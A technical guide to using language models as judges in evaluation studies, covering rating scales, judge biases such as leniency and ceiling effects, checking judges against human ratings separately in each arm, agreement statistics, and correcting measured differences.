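In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, including tests of toxicity, truthfulness and summary quality. They compared the judges' average scores with the students' using the intraclass correlation, which falls if the judges' scores are shifted or compressed as well as if they rank the items differently. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale for four of the six benchmarks, on 0–100 for sentence similarity and on 0–10 for MT-Bench.

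Raters could use fractions on every scale, so 0–5 was no coarser than 0–100, and this result is not evidence that about five grades is best. The experiment compared ranges of numbers and had no yes/no condition. The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is also small. Gemini's figure on the 0–100 scale varied by much more than that, from 0.70 to 0.78, depending on the judge's randomness setting. The finding that 0–10 does worst is somewhat firmer, since it held for all but one of the six judges.

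The scale a prompt requests can affect a judge's ratings beyond changing their range. Li and colleagues rescaled each judge's scores to a common range and compared them across the three scales. For sentence similarity and toxicity, the scores agreed closely, with intraclass correlations of about 0.94 to 0.95. For the open-ended answers in MT-Bench, the average correlation was about 0.74, and Mistral 7B's was only 0.48. Two studies of open-ended answers that used different scales are therefore hard to compare, even if they used the same judge.

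Judges differ most on the middle grades. In the experiment by Verma and colleagues, 94% to 97% of the disagreements between judges involved the half mark. Dropping it would remove most of the disagreement, but the team then has to decide whether plans that got a half mark count as correct or as failed, and that decision can change which judge looks best. Suppose two judges each give the right verdict on 80 of 100 plans. Judge A gives half marks to 20 plans that deserve full marks, and judge B gives half marks to 20 that deserve none. If plans with half marks count as correct, A is right about all 100 plans and B about 80. If they count as failed, the order reverses. So if the ranking of judges changes after grades are merged, the change is partly a result of the merging rule.

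Reducing the labels to two before combining the judges' votes, rather than after, can also affect the result. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a test of social bias in language models, had three judges assign one of five labels to each of 8,000 explanations. In 672 cases, each judge chose a different label. The paper reports that reducing the labels to biased or unbiased before the vote changed 171 conclusions, compared with letting one judge break the tie.

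Grades have a separate problem, because their average depends on the numbers assigned to them. In the earlier example, the true averages of 0.60 and 0.50 assume that a seriously misleading answer is twice as bad as a partly misleading one. The treated arm is better if that ratio is above 1.5 and worse if it is below. According to *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), earlier work on surveys showed that almost any finding from ordered answers can be reversed by changing the spacing between grades while keeping their order. The paper calculates the least distorted spacing that would reverse a given result. If only an absurd spacing would reverse it, the finding is fairly safe.

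A yes/no rating has this problem too. It also assigns values to the grades, and rather extreme ones, since all grades on the same side of the cutoff count the same. The simplest remedy is to report the difference at every cutoff. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) points out that an ordered rating has one fewer such effect than it has grades, and that a yes/no version can estimate only one of them. In the example, the two effects are a 10-point rise in answers that are at least partly misleading and a 20-point fall in seriously misleading ones. Reporting both lets readers decide how to weigh them.

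### How judges misuse number scales

Judges tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which psychologists call central tendency. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines it in clinical scoring, where mistakes at the ends are the most serious because they can change who gets further screening. Central tendency narrows the range of scores, which shrinks the measured difference between arms.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) measured how much of a five-point scale judges used when rating answers known to be right or wrong. Right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points out of a possible 4. When the judges could see the correct answer, the averages moved to 4.90 and 1.60, and the gap grew to 3.30. Because the judges used more of the scale when they could see the correct answer, much of what looks like central tendency may be uncertainty about which answers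 are right. If so, giving the judge better information will help more than telling it to use the whole scale.

Other judges are lenient. A language model told to give its lowest rating to chief executives in the bottom 20% by performance gave it to only about 0.2% of those it rated. Rating five executives at a time raised that to 0.8%. With job applications of deliberately varied quality, the model differentiated better when it saw several at once and when its prompt specified how many should get each rating. In a comparison, however, requiring the same spread of ratings within each arm would give both arms the same average, whatever the training did. A required spread can work only if each batch mixes unlabelled answers from both arms.

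Leniency can affect one arm of a comparison more than the other. In the experiment by Verma and colleagues, the default of 1 gave undeserved credit mainly to weak models. Changing the default to 0.5 brought the judges 5.6 points closer to the rule-based scorer for hard tasks attempted by SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model, but only 0.4 points closer for Llama-3.3-70B. The original prompt would therefore have understated the gap between a weak model and a strong one.

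Results can even reverse when a judge rarely uses one grade. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as friends or partners, with low scores for keeping a boundary. Its tests subtract a control score from a treatment score. When a second judge repeated the ratings, it rarely gave a 0, so it scored many responses as neutral that the first judge had scored as keeping a boundary. The average control score rose from 0.29 to 1.21. In one set of 24 tests, the number of significant results fell from 22 to 12, and significance differed between the two judges in 10 tests. Both Claude models, which had the lowest control scores, appeared to improve under the treatment with the second judge's ratings.

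The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, so a team that had checked only the ranking would have seen no problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* raises the same concern about essay scoring, where judges often replace purpose-built scoring models on the basis of agreement statistics alone. Placing students and monitoring their progress depend on properties such as severity and stability, not on agreement about the ranking. Correlation does not measure severity, because adding a point to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

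Statistical models can adjust for severity when several judges share the work. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. For each pair of neighbouring grades, it assumes that

log(probability of the higher grade / probability of the lower grade) = ability of the model − difficulty of the task − severity of the judge − threshold between the two grades

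The thresholds need not be equally spaced, so the step from 1 to 2 can differ in size from the step from 4 to 5. The statistical model prevents an evaluated model from ranking higher merely because its judge was lenient. But it gives each judge a single severity, so it would not correct for a judge that is lenient towards only one arm.

The numbers on a scale may also influence the verdict. A negative number, for example, may suggest something bad however the prompt defines it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) included a scale from −3 to 3 in its comparison of judging set-ups, and recalculated its toxicity results without that scale to check whether it was responsible for them.

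*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a check that needs no human ratings. The team has the judge rate the same answers again, both with the original scale and with a reversed one where 1 means what 5 meant before, then converts the reversed scores back. If the scores change more with the reversed scale than with the original, the judge is responding to the numbers as well as to their definitions. Named grades such as "partly misleading" should reduce this risk, although the wording may also bias a judge.

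### How a ceiling creates a false interaction

Researchers often ask whether a treatment works better in one condition than in another, a difference called an interaction. They estimate it by subtracting the treatment's effect in one condition from its effect in the other. If the treatment pushes ratings to the end of the scale in one condition, the scale can't record the full effect there, which can produce an apparent interaction where none exists.

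Suppose the team tests its training on ordinary questions and on questions where the user presses for a particular answer, and the judge scores honesty from 1 to 5. Suppose also that each answer has a true honesty score with no upper or lower limit, so an answer can be better than a 5 requires. The training raises the average true score by 0.8 points in both conditions, and true scores are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 1. The judge makes no mistakes, but it has to record true scores above 5 as 5 and those below 1 as 1.

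| Scale and condition | Control | Treated | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited scale, ordinary questions | 4.60 | 5.40 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited scale, user pressure | 3.00 | 3.80 | 0.80 |
| Recorded scores, ordinary questions | 4.37 | 4.77 | 0.40 |
| Recorded scores, user pressure | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.74 |

The team would report that its training works almost twice as well under pressure. With 500 answers in each of the four groups, this false interaction would be almost five standard errors from zero, and a larger sample would make it look more certain. It appears because 66% of the treated answers to ordinary questions are at the ceiling, so the scale cannot record most of their improvement.

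Rounding is one of two other features of rating scales that have the same effect. In an example from *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a hidden score is 2.2, the boundary between grades 2 and 3 is 2.5, and each of two changes adds 0.2. Either change alone leaves the grade at 2, but both together raise it to 3. The paper also tested its method on simulated data that had no interactions before rounding. The method raised more false alarms than it should have, and the paper attributes the excess to interactions that rounding created.

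A scale that flattens gradually towards its ends can also create a false interaction. A common S-shaped curve (the logistic) turns hidden scores of −2, −1 and 0 into ratings of 12, 27 and 50 out of 100. Starting from −2, two changes of one unit each add 15 points separately but 38 together, instead of 30, which looks like an interaction of 8 points. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) shows that the false interaction is positive when all the ratings are below the midpoint and negative when all are above it. The paper adds that this curve does not predict the interaction in the paper's own data, so not every interaction should be attributed to the scale.

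Yes/no ratings can also show different effects for the same shift when two conditions start with different yes rates. In the cutoff model, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations raised the yes rate by 7.9 percentage points when the cutoff was at the mean, but by only 2.4 points when 5% of outputs were above the cutoff before the shift.

A quick check is to count how many ratings are at the top and bottom of the scale in each group. If there are many, the team can fit a Tobit model, which treats a top rating of 5 as "5 or higher" instead of exactly 5. *The As-If Machine* (2026) did this in a study of how AI-written scenarios change people's attitudes to policy risks. In the first experiment, under 1% of answers to the preferred-budget question were at the top, and the estimated effect rose only from 0.12 to 0.13. In the second, the scenarios raised the share of answers at the top by 7 to 11 percentage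 points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones.

The Tobit model relies on an assumed distribution beyond the end of the scale, where there are no data. Preventing the ceiling by choosing harder questions or adding a higher grade is better. An interaction in which the training helps in one condition and harms in the other is more convincing, because a ceiling alone cannot turn an improvement into a decline.

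### Paired choices, probabilities and checklists

A paired choice has no fixed cutoff, so it can register a change that would leave a yes/no verdict the same. The gain depends on how similar the two answers to each question are. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with an error-free judge, a study needs about 620 pairs if answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions. That is no better than a yes/no rating with the cutoff at the mean. If the scores of the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, the study needs only about 310 pairs.

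However, a win rate ignores the size of each win. If the treated answers are 0.2 points better on 80 questions and 3 points worse on the other 20, they win 80% of the pairs even though their average is 0.44 points lower. A paired choice also can't record that both answers are bad, so a safety study needs a separate rating of each answer. The team also needs to balance the order of the answers because of position bias.

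Some models let the team see the probability of each possible verdict as well as the verdict itself. The team can then use the weighted average

score = sum of (grade × the judge's probability for that grade)

If a judge gives grade 3 a probability of 60% and grade 4 a probability of 40%, the probability-weighted score is 3.4 instead of 3. With a yes/no rating, weighting shows a fall in the probability of yes from 90% to 70%, even though the verdict stays the same. But this probability measures how likely the judge is to say yes, not how misleading the answer is. A judge may be certain that an answer is slightly misleading, or unsure whether it contains a dangerous falsehood. Weighted scores also keep any bias the judge has, such as a preference for longer answers.

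A checklist adds up the answers to several yes/no criteria. Each criterion keeps the advantage of a single clear boundary, and the total can take many values. This may be why Sharma and colleagues lost so little by dropping partial credit. Their tasks had about 26 criteria each, with weights from −5 to 5, so a report's total could vary finely even when every criterion was yes or no. A single yes/no question about a whole report would have lost far more.

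The gain depends on whether the criteria carry separate information. Correlated criteria lose information in the same way as a panel of judges with correlated errors. Ten criteria with a correlation of 0.2 carry as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.9 only as much as 1.1. On Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests, correlations between the criteria on which judges scored the answers exceeded 0.93, a level at which five criteria are equivalent to about 1.06 independent ones. When DeepSeek-R1-32B was the judge, the criterion scores left more than 90% of the variation in its overall verdicts unexplained, so those verdicts depended mostly on something other than the listed criteria.

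Good answers are often good in several ways, so high correlations between criteria do not prove that a judge is failing to separate them. A team can test this by editing answers so that they fail one criterion and still meet the others. If the judge lowers its scores on all the criteria, the checklist is recording its general impression of the answer instead of separate judgments.

The wording of the criteria can matter as much as the number of grades. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to each criterion raised macro F1 by 1 to 3 points with yes/no ratings. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 20 points, roughly as much as moving from three grades to two had raised it.

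### Choosing a scale

A yes/no rating is the natural choice for measuring how often outputs meet a criterion that the team can define in advance, such as deleting a user's files. The prompt should define the criterion and include one example that meets it and one that doesn't.

If the question is whether outputs got better or worse in general, a scale of three to five grades, each with a written description, is safer than a yes/no rating because the team does not have to guess where on the quality range the change will occur. The team can also convert grades into yes/no verdicts later, but not the reverse. It should choose the main cutoff for that conversion before it sees the results.

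Paired choices work well for detecting small differences between two versions that answer the same questions, as long as a separate rating measures how good the answers are. Checklists suit long outputs that can fail in several unrelated ways. Scales of 0–10 or 0–100 have few advantages for an LLM judge unless the team can define the difference between neighbouring scores.

The training in the invented study is meant to make answers less misleading, which it might do by removing serious falsehoods or by adding missing caveats. Three grades (not, partly and seriously misleading) would cover both. Before rating all 1,000 answers, the team should try the prompt on about 50 from each arm. If nearly all of them get the same grade, the boundaries between grades are in the wrong place for this comparison, and the team should redraw them.

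## Checking the judge against human ratings

Whichever scale a team chooses, it needs to know how often the judge is wrong in each arm, which it can find out by having people rate some of the same answers. Crayton notes that researchers usually report the result as one accuracy or F1 figure for all arms together. That figure cannot show whether the errors favour one arm, but a check that can takes only a little more planning. The examples below return to the yes/no rating, where each arm's table has four cells instead of the nine needed for three grades.

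### Designing the check

In the invented study, the team could proceed as follows.

1. It draws questions at random from the 500 and takes both arms' answers to each.
2. It shuffles the answers, removes anything that shows which arm they came from, and hides the judge's verdicts.
3. It gives the raters the rubric that the judge used. They may take longer than the judge and look up facts, but they should apply the same definition of "misleading".
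4. It has two people rate each answer independently, and a third rate those on which they disagree. It keeps the original ratings, which show how firm the reference is.
5. It compares the judge with the settled human ratings in each arm separately, and reports all four counts: catches, false alarms, misses and correct passes.

Hiding the judge's verdicts from human raters matters because people, like models, are open to suggestion. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* cites research in which seeing an earlier rating shifted the ratings people gave. Raters who saw the judge's verdict would probably agree with it too often, making the judge look better than it is.

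Using more than one rater helps because a single rater's mistakes can look like the judge's. Suppose the judge were perfect, and one person who gets 10% of answers wrong at random supplied the reference ratings. In the control arm, that person would correctly call 27% of the answers misleading and wrongly call another 7% misleading. The judge would disagree about the 7%, so its sensitivity would appear to be 27/34, or 0.79. In the treated arm, where fewer answers are misleading, it would appear to be 18/26, or 0.69. The team would wrongly conclude that its judge was flawed and that the judge's errors differed between the arms. If two such people rated every answer and a third settled disagreements, and their mistakes were independent, the two figures would be 0.94 and 0.90.

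### How many answers to rate

The number depends on which error the team wants to measure and how precisely. To estimate a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, it needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

For a false-alarm rate of 10% and a margin of 5 points, the team needs about 140 rated answers (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025). These must all be true negatives, meaning answers that are not misleading, because only those can produce false alarms. In the control arm 70% of answers are true negatives, so the team has to rate about 200 answers to get 140. In the treated arm it has to rate 175. Drawing 200 questions is enough for both arms.

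Sensitivity is harder to measure when failures are rare. The same 200 questions would yield only 60 misleading control answers and 40 misleading treated ones, so the margins of error would be about 10 and 12 points. A margin of 5 points would require about 246 misleading answers per arm, but the treated arm contains only 100.

If the team measures each arm's false-alarm rate to within 5 points, the difference between the two rates is uncertain by about 7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% in one arm and 20% in the other, the team would need about 200 true negatives per arm. To have the same chance of detecting the 3-point drop in sensitivity in Schultzberg's example, from 0.90 to 0.87, it would need nearly 1,800 true positives per arm. A check of ordinary size will miss small differences in error, so a team that finds none should report the interval for the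 difference instead of writing that the errors were equal.

The team can also estimate the distortion directly as the difference between the arms' net errors. With 200 human-rated answers per arm and equal judge error, the 95% interval around that difference extends about 7 points either way. This check has a 79% chance of detecting the 11-point distortion that arises when specificity falls to 0.80 in the treated arm, but only a 13% chance of detecting the 3-point distortion caused by ordinary attenuation.

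### Agreement and chance

Published checks use many statistics. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) lists accuracy, two kinds of correlation, Cohen's kappa and the intraclass correlation among the common ones. Accuracy, or raw agreement, is the easiest to understand but also the easiest to inflate.

Suppose that 90% of outputs are fine and a judge answers "fine" every time. It agrees with the human ratings on 90% of outputs without having read any of them. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rates:

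kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge labels every output "fine" and the humans label 90% of them "fine", so observed agreement is 0.90. Chance agreement is also 1.00 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.10 = 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. F1 reveals the problem only if the researchers count bad outputs as the positive class, which gives an F1 of 0. If they count fine outputs as the positive class, F1 is 0.95.

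Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on how common the property is. In the table below, the judge from the invented study keeps the same sensitivity and specificity, and only the share of misleading answers changes. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or (J + 1) / 2.

| Judge | Share misleading | Raw agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
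| Always answers "not misleading" | 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Invented study's judge | 10% | 89% | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Invented study's judge | 30% | 87% | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Invented study's judge | 2% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.85 |

Raw agreement ranks the useless judge above the real one on the same outputs. Kappa ranks them correctly, but it falls from 0.69 to 0.21 when misleading answers become rare, even though the judge has not changed. A team comparing two arms with different true rates could therefore mistake a difference in kappa for a change in the judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) uses Youden's J to argue for evaluating LLM judges by balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the better choice for comparing one judge across samples, but it does not show whether false positives or false negatives are more common. A reader with the four counts for each arm can calculate any of these measures.

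### Agreement in a large audit

Norman and colleagues audited 21 judges and measured how far raw agreement and kappa diverge on three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which of two chatbot answers human experts preferred, JudgeBench records which of two answers is objectively correct, and RewardBench records which of two answers its makers marked as better.

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points below its exact match (raw agreement). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with an exact match of 85%. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

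Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, though Norman and colleagues attribute it to that. They put chance agreement at about one third on MT-Bench because a verdict can be A, B or a tie. With 85% agreement, that rate would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.77, well above the values they found. The treatment of ties probably accounts for much of the rest. Their exact match leaves out every pair that the human called a tie, while their kappa appears to include those pairs. For example, if a fifth of the human verdicts were ties, the rest divided evenly between A and B, and the judge never declared a tie, 85% agreement on the other pairs would mean only 68% agreement on all pairs. The chance rate would then be 40%, and kappa would be 0.47.

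Leaving out ties can raise the agreement rate considerably. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support replies, each pair of the three judges agreed on 66% to 76% of comparisons when ties counted, and on 82% to 91% when ties were left out. A study that reports an agreement rate should therefore state how it handled ties.

The audit also shows that a judge's results on one task may not hold for another. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.45 to 0.46), but their kappas on JudgeBench were 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A team that wants to detect misleading answers learns little from a judge's agreement with people's preferences between chatbots.

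Repeatability was an even poorer guide. Qwen 3 8B, whose strong position bias was described earlier, was the most repeatable of the judges tested for repeatability but had the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench.

From these results Norman and colleagues derive a minimum protocol for checking a judge:

- Report kappa, or the related statistic Krippendorff's alpha, beside any exact-match figure, and treat it as the main result.
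- Judge each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
- Run the judge at least three times at its lowest randomness setting, with stored responses switched off.
- Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
- If repeatability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

This is a sensible way to reject a bad judge before a study begins. But a judge could pass all five steps and still make more errors in the treated arm, because none of the steps compares errors between arms.

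They also suggest giving length bias less prominence, since no judge's verdicts correlated above 0.011 with the difference in length between two answers. That advice is harder to accept because the two Gemini 2.5 models, which were among the judges they tested, clearly preferred padded answers in Soumik's experiment. A correlation across ordinary pairs mixes the effect of length with that of quality, whereas Soumik changed only the length.

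### Correlation and harsh judges

Many studies of graded ratings report the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, but correlation does not measure severity, meaning how harshly or leniently the judge scores overall. *LLM Judges as Raters* shows how large a difference in severity a correlation can leave undetected. In that study, twelve judges each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

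On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. Yet the twelve correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, and Sonnet's (0.53) was slightly higher than Llama's (0.50). Trained human raters differ far less in severity. On four sets of English essays, two trained raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the gap between the highest and lowest judge averages was 15% to 33% of the scale.

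If a judge is equally harsh on both arms, the harshness cancels when the team subtracts the averages, but not when it counts how many answers reach a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed under human scoring but failed under the harshest of the cheaper judges.

A judge's harshness also doesn't cancel out if the judge changes between the arms. Scores fell by 133 points on average when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5 as the judge. A team can catch such changes by rescoring a fixed set of answers at intervals. In the audit's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

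The judges' harshness also varied from essay to essay. On two of the four English sets, all 11 judges tested were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, which compresses the scale and shrinks the measured difference between arms. The pattern was absent in one of the other sets and reversed in the other. The audit sorted essays by one human rater's scores and measured harshness against the other rater's, because random error in a single set of scores can by itself make the scale look compressed.

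A rank correlation and a statistic based on absolute scores are more informative together. If the ranks agree well but the scores do not, the judge's main problem is that it is too harsh or too lenient. If both agree poorly, recalibration will not help much. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, compared the two statistics for three judges that scored 200 outputs for each of its measures. The statistics were nearly identical, so the judges disagreed about which outputs were better as well as about how severely to mark them.

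### An audit by arm

Crayton's audit shows what checking a judge separately in each arm can reveal. The study measured how often six models made unsupported claims when asked about 180 invented cities, films and scientists. Each model answered every question under six prompts, some of which pressed it to treat the subject as real. An automatic scorer labelled the responses with fixed rules and sent ambiguous ones to an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

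To check the scorer, Crayton drew a balanced sample of 288 responses, 48 for each prompt. The scorer agreed with the reference label on 92.4% of them and had a pooled F1 of 0.916. The errors on individual prompts looked less reassuring than these overall figures, which most readers would accept as good evidence that the scorer worked.

| Prompt | False alarms / true negatives | False-positive rate (95% interval) | Net error |
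|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 7 / 21 | 33.3% (17 to 55%) | +14.6 points |
| Soft cue | 1 / 38 | 2.6% (1 to 14%) | −4.2 points |
| Neutral | 1 / 25 | 4.0% (1 to 20%) | +2.1 points |
| Existence | 3 / 32 | 9.4% (3 to 24%) | +4.2 points |
| Confidence | 5 / 28 | 17.9% (8 to 36%) | +10.4 points |
| Authority | 1 / 20 | 5.0% (1 to 24%) | +2.1 points |

The intervals are wide because each rate is based on only 20 to 38 true negatives, and a test of whether the six rates differ gave a p-value of 0.105. The sample was too small to establish that the scorer's errors were unequal, but relying on the pooled F1 means assuming they were equal, and the sample was far too small to justify that.

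Crayton then tested the comparisons. The scorer and the reference rater both labelled 1,200 responses, one to each of four follow-up prompts for 300 combinations of model and question. The neutral follow-up asked the model to reconsider. The certainty follow-up expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The confidence follow-up did too, but also said that the thing in question existed and asked for an answer without hedging. The fourth told the model to assume the thing existed and answer directly.

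| Comparison | Difference by the scorer | Difference by the reference rater (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty minus neutral | +9.3 points | +2.3 points (−3.2 to +7.8) |
| Confidence minus neutral | +11.3 points | +7.0 points (+2.1 to +11.8) |
| Confidence minus assumed existence | −16.3 points | −16.7 points (−22.3 to −11.1) |

One of the three results almost disappeared when measured with the reference labels. Expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points under the scorer's labels, but by only 2.3 points under the reference labels, with an interval that includes zero. The scorer overstated this difference by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). It also overstated the second result, which still held under the reference labels, and got the third about right. The scorer was adequate for one comparison and misleading for another, even though its pooled accuracy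 was the same for both.

Crayton's reference raters were LLMs, not humans. Mistral Large 3 supplied the labels in both tables, and MiniMax M3 was a second rater. The two disagreed on only 4.75% of the 1,200 responses, and the certainty effect was 2.3 points with either rater's labels, but two models can make the same mistake. The audit therefore shows that a scorer can disagree with another rater more in one arm than in another, without showing that the reference rater was right. Changing seven of the 600 labels behind the 2.3-point difference would bring it to zero.

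Crayton also took a separate sample of 550 responses that deliberately included many difficult ones. The scorer's F1 was 0.669 on this hard sample, compared with 0.916 on the balanced one. Its precision fell from 95.8% to 66.7% for the neutral prompt and from 96.6% to 63.3% for the authority prompt. Teams often look at hard cases first because they expect to find faults there. Such a sample helps show what kinds of responses a judge gets wrong, but its error rates are too high to apply to the whole study, just as those from an easy sample would be too low.

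In the audit, the "existence" prompt allowed the model to answer hypothetically. A model that described the plot of an imaginary film after this prompt was following instructions, so its response did not mean the same thing as an invented plot after a neutral prompt. More accurate scoring cannot fix this kind of comparison, so a team should confirm that a yes verdict means the same thing in both arms before collecting human ratings. Crayton also recommends deciding in advance how much distortion to accept and repeating the check whenever the judge, its prompt or the models under test change.

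### When people disagree

All of these checks treat the human rating as correct, but people often disagree about qualities such as helpfulness or honesty. One response is to compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *MT-Bench*'s human raters agreed with each other only 81% of the time when ties were left out, so a judge can't be expected to agree with them 95% of the time. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between human raters and counted a judge as human-like if its own average kappa was within one standard deviation of that. The judges that passed had kappas from 0.781 to 0.816.

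The benchmark is a fair guide to what agreement is achievable, but a judge that passes it can still distort a comparison. Suppose two people each misjudge 10% of answers at random, so they agree with each other 82% of the time. A judge also misjudges 10% of answers overall, but all its errors are in the treated arm. Its average agreement with either person is also 82% if the judge's mistakes are independent of theirs, so it could pass as human on the test in *Judge's Verdict*. Yet if those errors are all false alarms, the measured rate in the treated arm of the invented study is 40% instead of 20%, and a real fall of 10 points looks like a rise of 10.

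Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that some answers have more than one reasonable rating because the criteria can be interpreted in more than one way. They call this rating indeterminacy. Most checks nevertheless use forced choice, in which each rater has to pick a single option, so they don't record whether the rater would also have accepted another.

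Suppose ten people rate an answer that omits a rare side effect of a drug, and four call it misleading while six do not. The six may be sure that it is not misleading, or they may think both ratings are defensible and have chosen "not misleading" only because they had to choose. The forced-choice results are identical in both cases, but a judge that answers "misleading" contradicts six raters in the first case and none in the second. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that forced-choice ratings cannot in general distinguish such cases, even if the raters make no mistakes.

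People and models may settle doubtful cases differently, and this affects the choice of judge. If people tend towards "no" when both ratings seem reasonable and a judge tends towards "yes", the judge will appear to make errors that the raters would not call errors. A worse judge that shares the raters' habit will score higher. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that forced-choice checks, which make raters pick one option, selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by their own method, which asks raters to mark every option they consider reasonable (a "response set").

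In the earlier version's test on toxic comments, the standard check selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Guerdan and colleagues assumed that 30% of raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Claude then agreed with the human raters on whether to allow or remove a comment in 55% of cases, and Mistral Small in 84%. If none of those raters would have accepted "toxic", the result reversed, with 61% for Claude and 6% for Mistral. The models are old and the 30% is an assumption, but the reversal shows that the choice of judge can depend on whether raters would have accepted a second answer, which the original raters never indicated.

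Indeterminacy causes the most trouble in a comparison when one arm has more doubtful answers than the other. The training in the invented study might replace flat falsehoods with vague statements that a reader could take either way. If 20% of the treated answers and 5% of the control answers are doubtful, and people count them as misleading but the judge does not, the difference between the arms will be 15 points larger under the judge's ratings than under the human ratings. Neither figure is wrong, because the judge and the people are using different definitions of "misleading".

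The team can handle this by giving raters another option, "either rating is defensible", and telling them when to use it. It can then calculate the difference between the arms twice, counting the answers marked this way once as misleading and once as not. If the training looks better both ways, these answers don't change the conclusion. When checking the judge, the team should count a verdict as an error only if it falls outside what the raters considered reasonable.

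Collecting more ratings per item also helps. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, a decision based on one person's rating differed from the decision of the full rater population for 30% of items. Going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement measure did. With a "maybe" option, one rating per item worked about as well as three without it.

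Some disagreements come from oversights. If one rater noticed a false date and the other did not, the answer has a correct rating, which a short discussion will find or the third rater in the procedure above can settle. When raters disagree because they understand "misleading" differently, a majority vote only hides the problem, and the team should either clarify the rubric or record the answer as doubtful.

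### Outputs of known quality

A team can avoid some of these difficulties by giving the judge answers whose quality the team already knows. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* did this with right and wrong answers from three benchmarks. Showing the judges the correct answer widened the gap between their scores for right and wrong answers from 1.59 to 3.30 points. It also raised the share of right answers that got a 4 or 5 from 73.3% to 97.5%.

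The statistical model that the study fitted to its ratings passed the usual checks, which test whether the calculations have settled on stable estimates. Those checks did not reveal that the judges were poor at telling correct items from incorrect ones. The study therefore recommends setting aside some items of known quality, reporting how well the judge tells them apart, and distrusting the scores if it does so badly.

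The size of the change also shows that the judge must have the same information during the check as when it rates the team's outputs. If the team supplied the correct answers during the check but not when rating its 1,000 outputs, it would test a much better judge than the one it used. Other context must match too, because when judges in the study saw what other models had said about a question, some raised their ratings of an unchanged answer and others lowered them.

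Known answers are most useful for measuring sensitivity, because the team can make as many misleading answers as it needs. It might take answers that the human raters passed from each arm, insert one false statement into each, and count how many the judge flags. With about 100 altered answers per arm, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 0.90 in one arm and 0.75 in the other. Inserting the same false statement into both arms' answers to a question makes the comparison fairer.

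An inserted falsehood is probably easier to spot than one the model wrote, so the judge's sensitivity is likely lower on real answers than on this test. The test also doesn't measure how well the judge catches omissions, unless the team creates some by deleting necessary caveats. The test complements the random sample of real answers, which is still the only source of error rates for the answers the study compares.

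## Correcting a measured difference with human ratings

The human ratings that reveal a judge's errors also let the team correct the result. The answers that both people and the judge have rated form the calibration set, which the team uses to estimate what people would have found if they had rated every answer.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

One method comes from disease screening, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. It starts from the formula for the measured rate, (1 − specificity) + J × true rate, and solves it for the true rate:

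true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / J

In the control arm of the invented study, the judge flags 31% of answers, so the corrected rate is (0.31 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.30. In the treated arm it flags 24%, so the corrected rate is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.20. The corrected difference is 10 percentage points, which equals the true difference.

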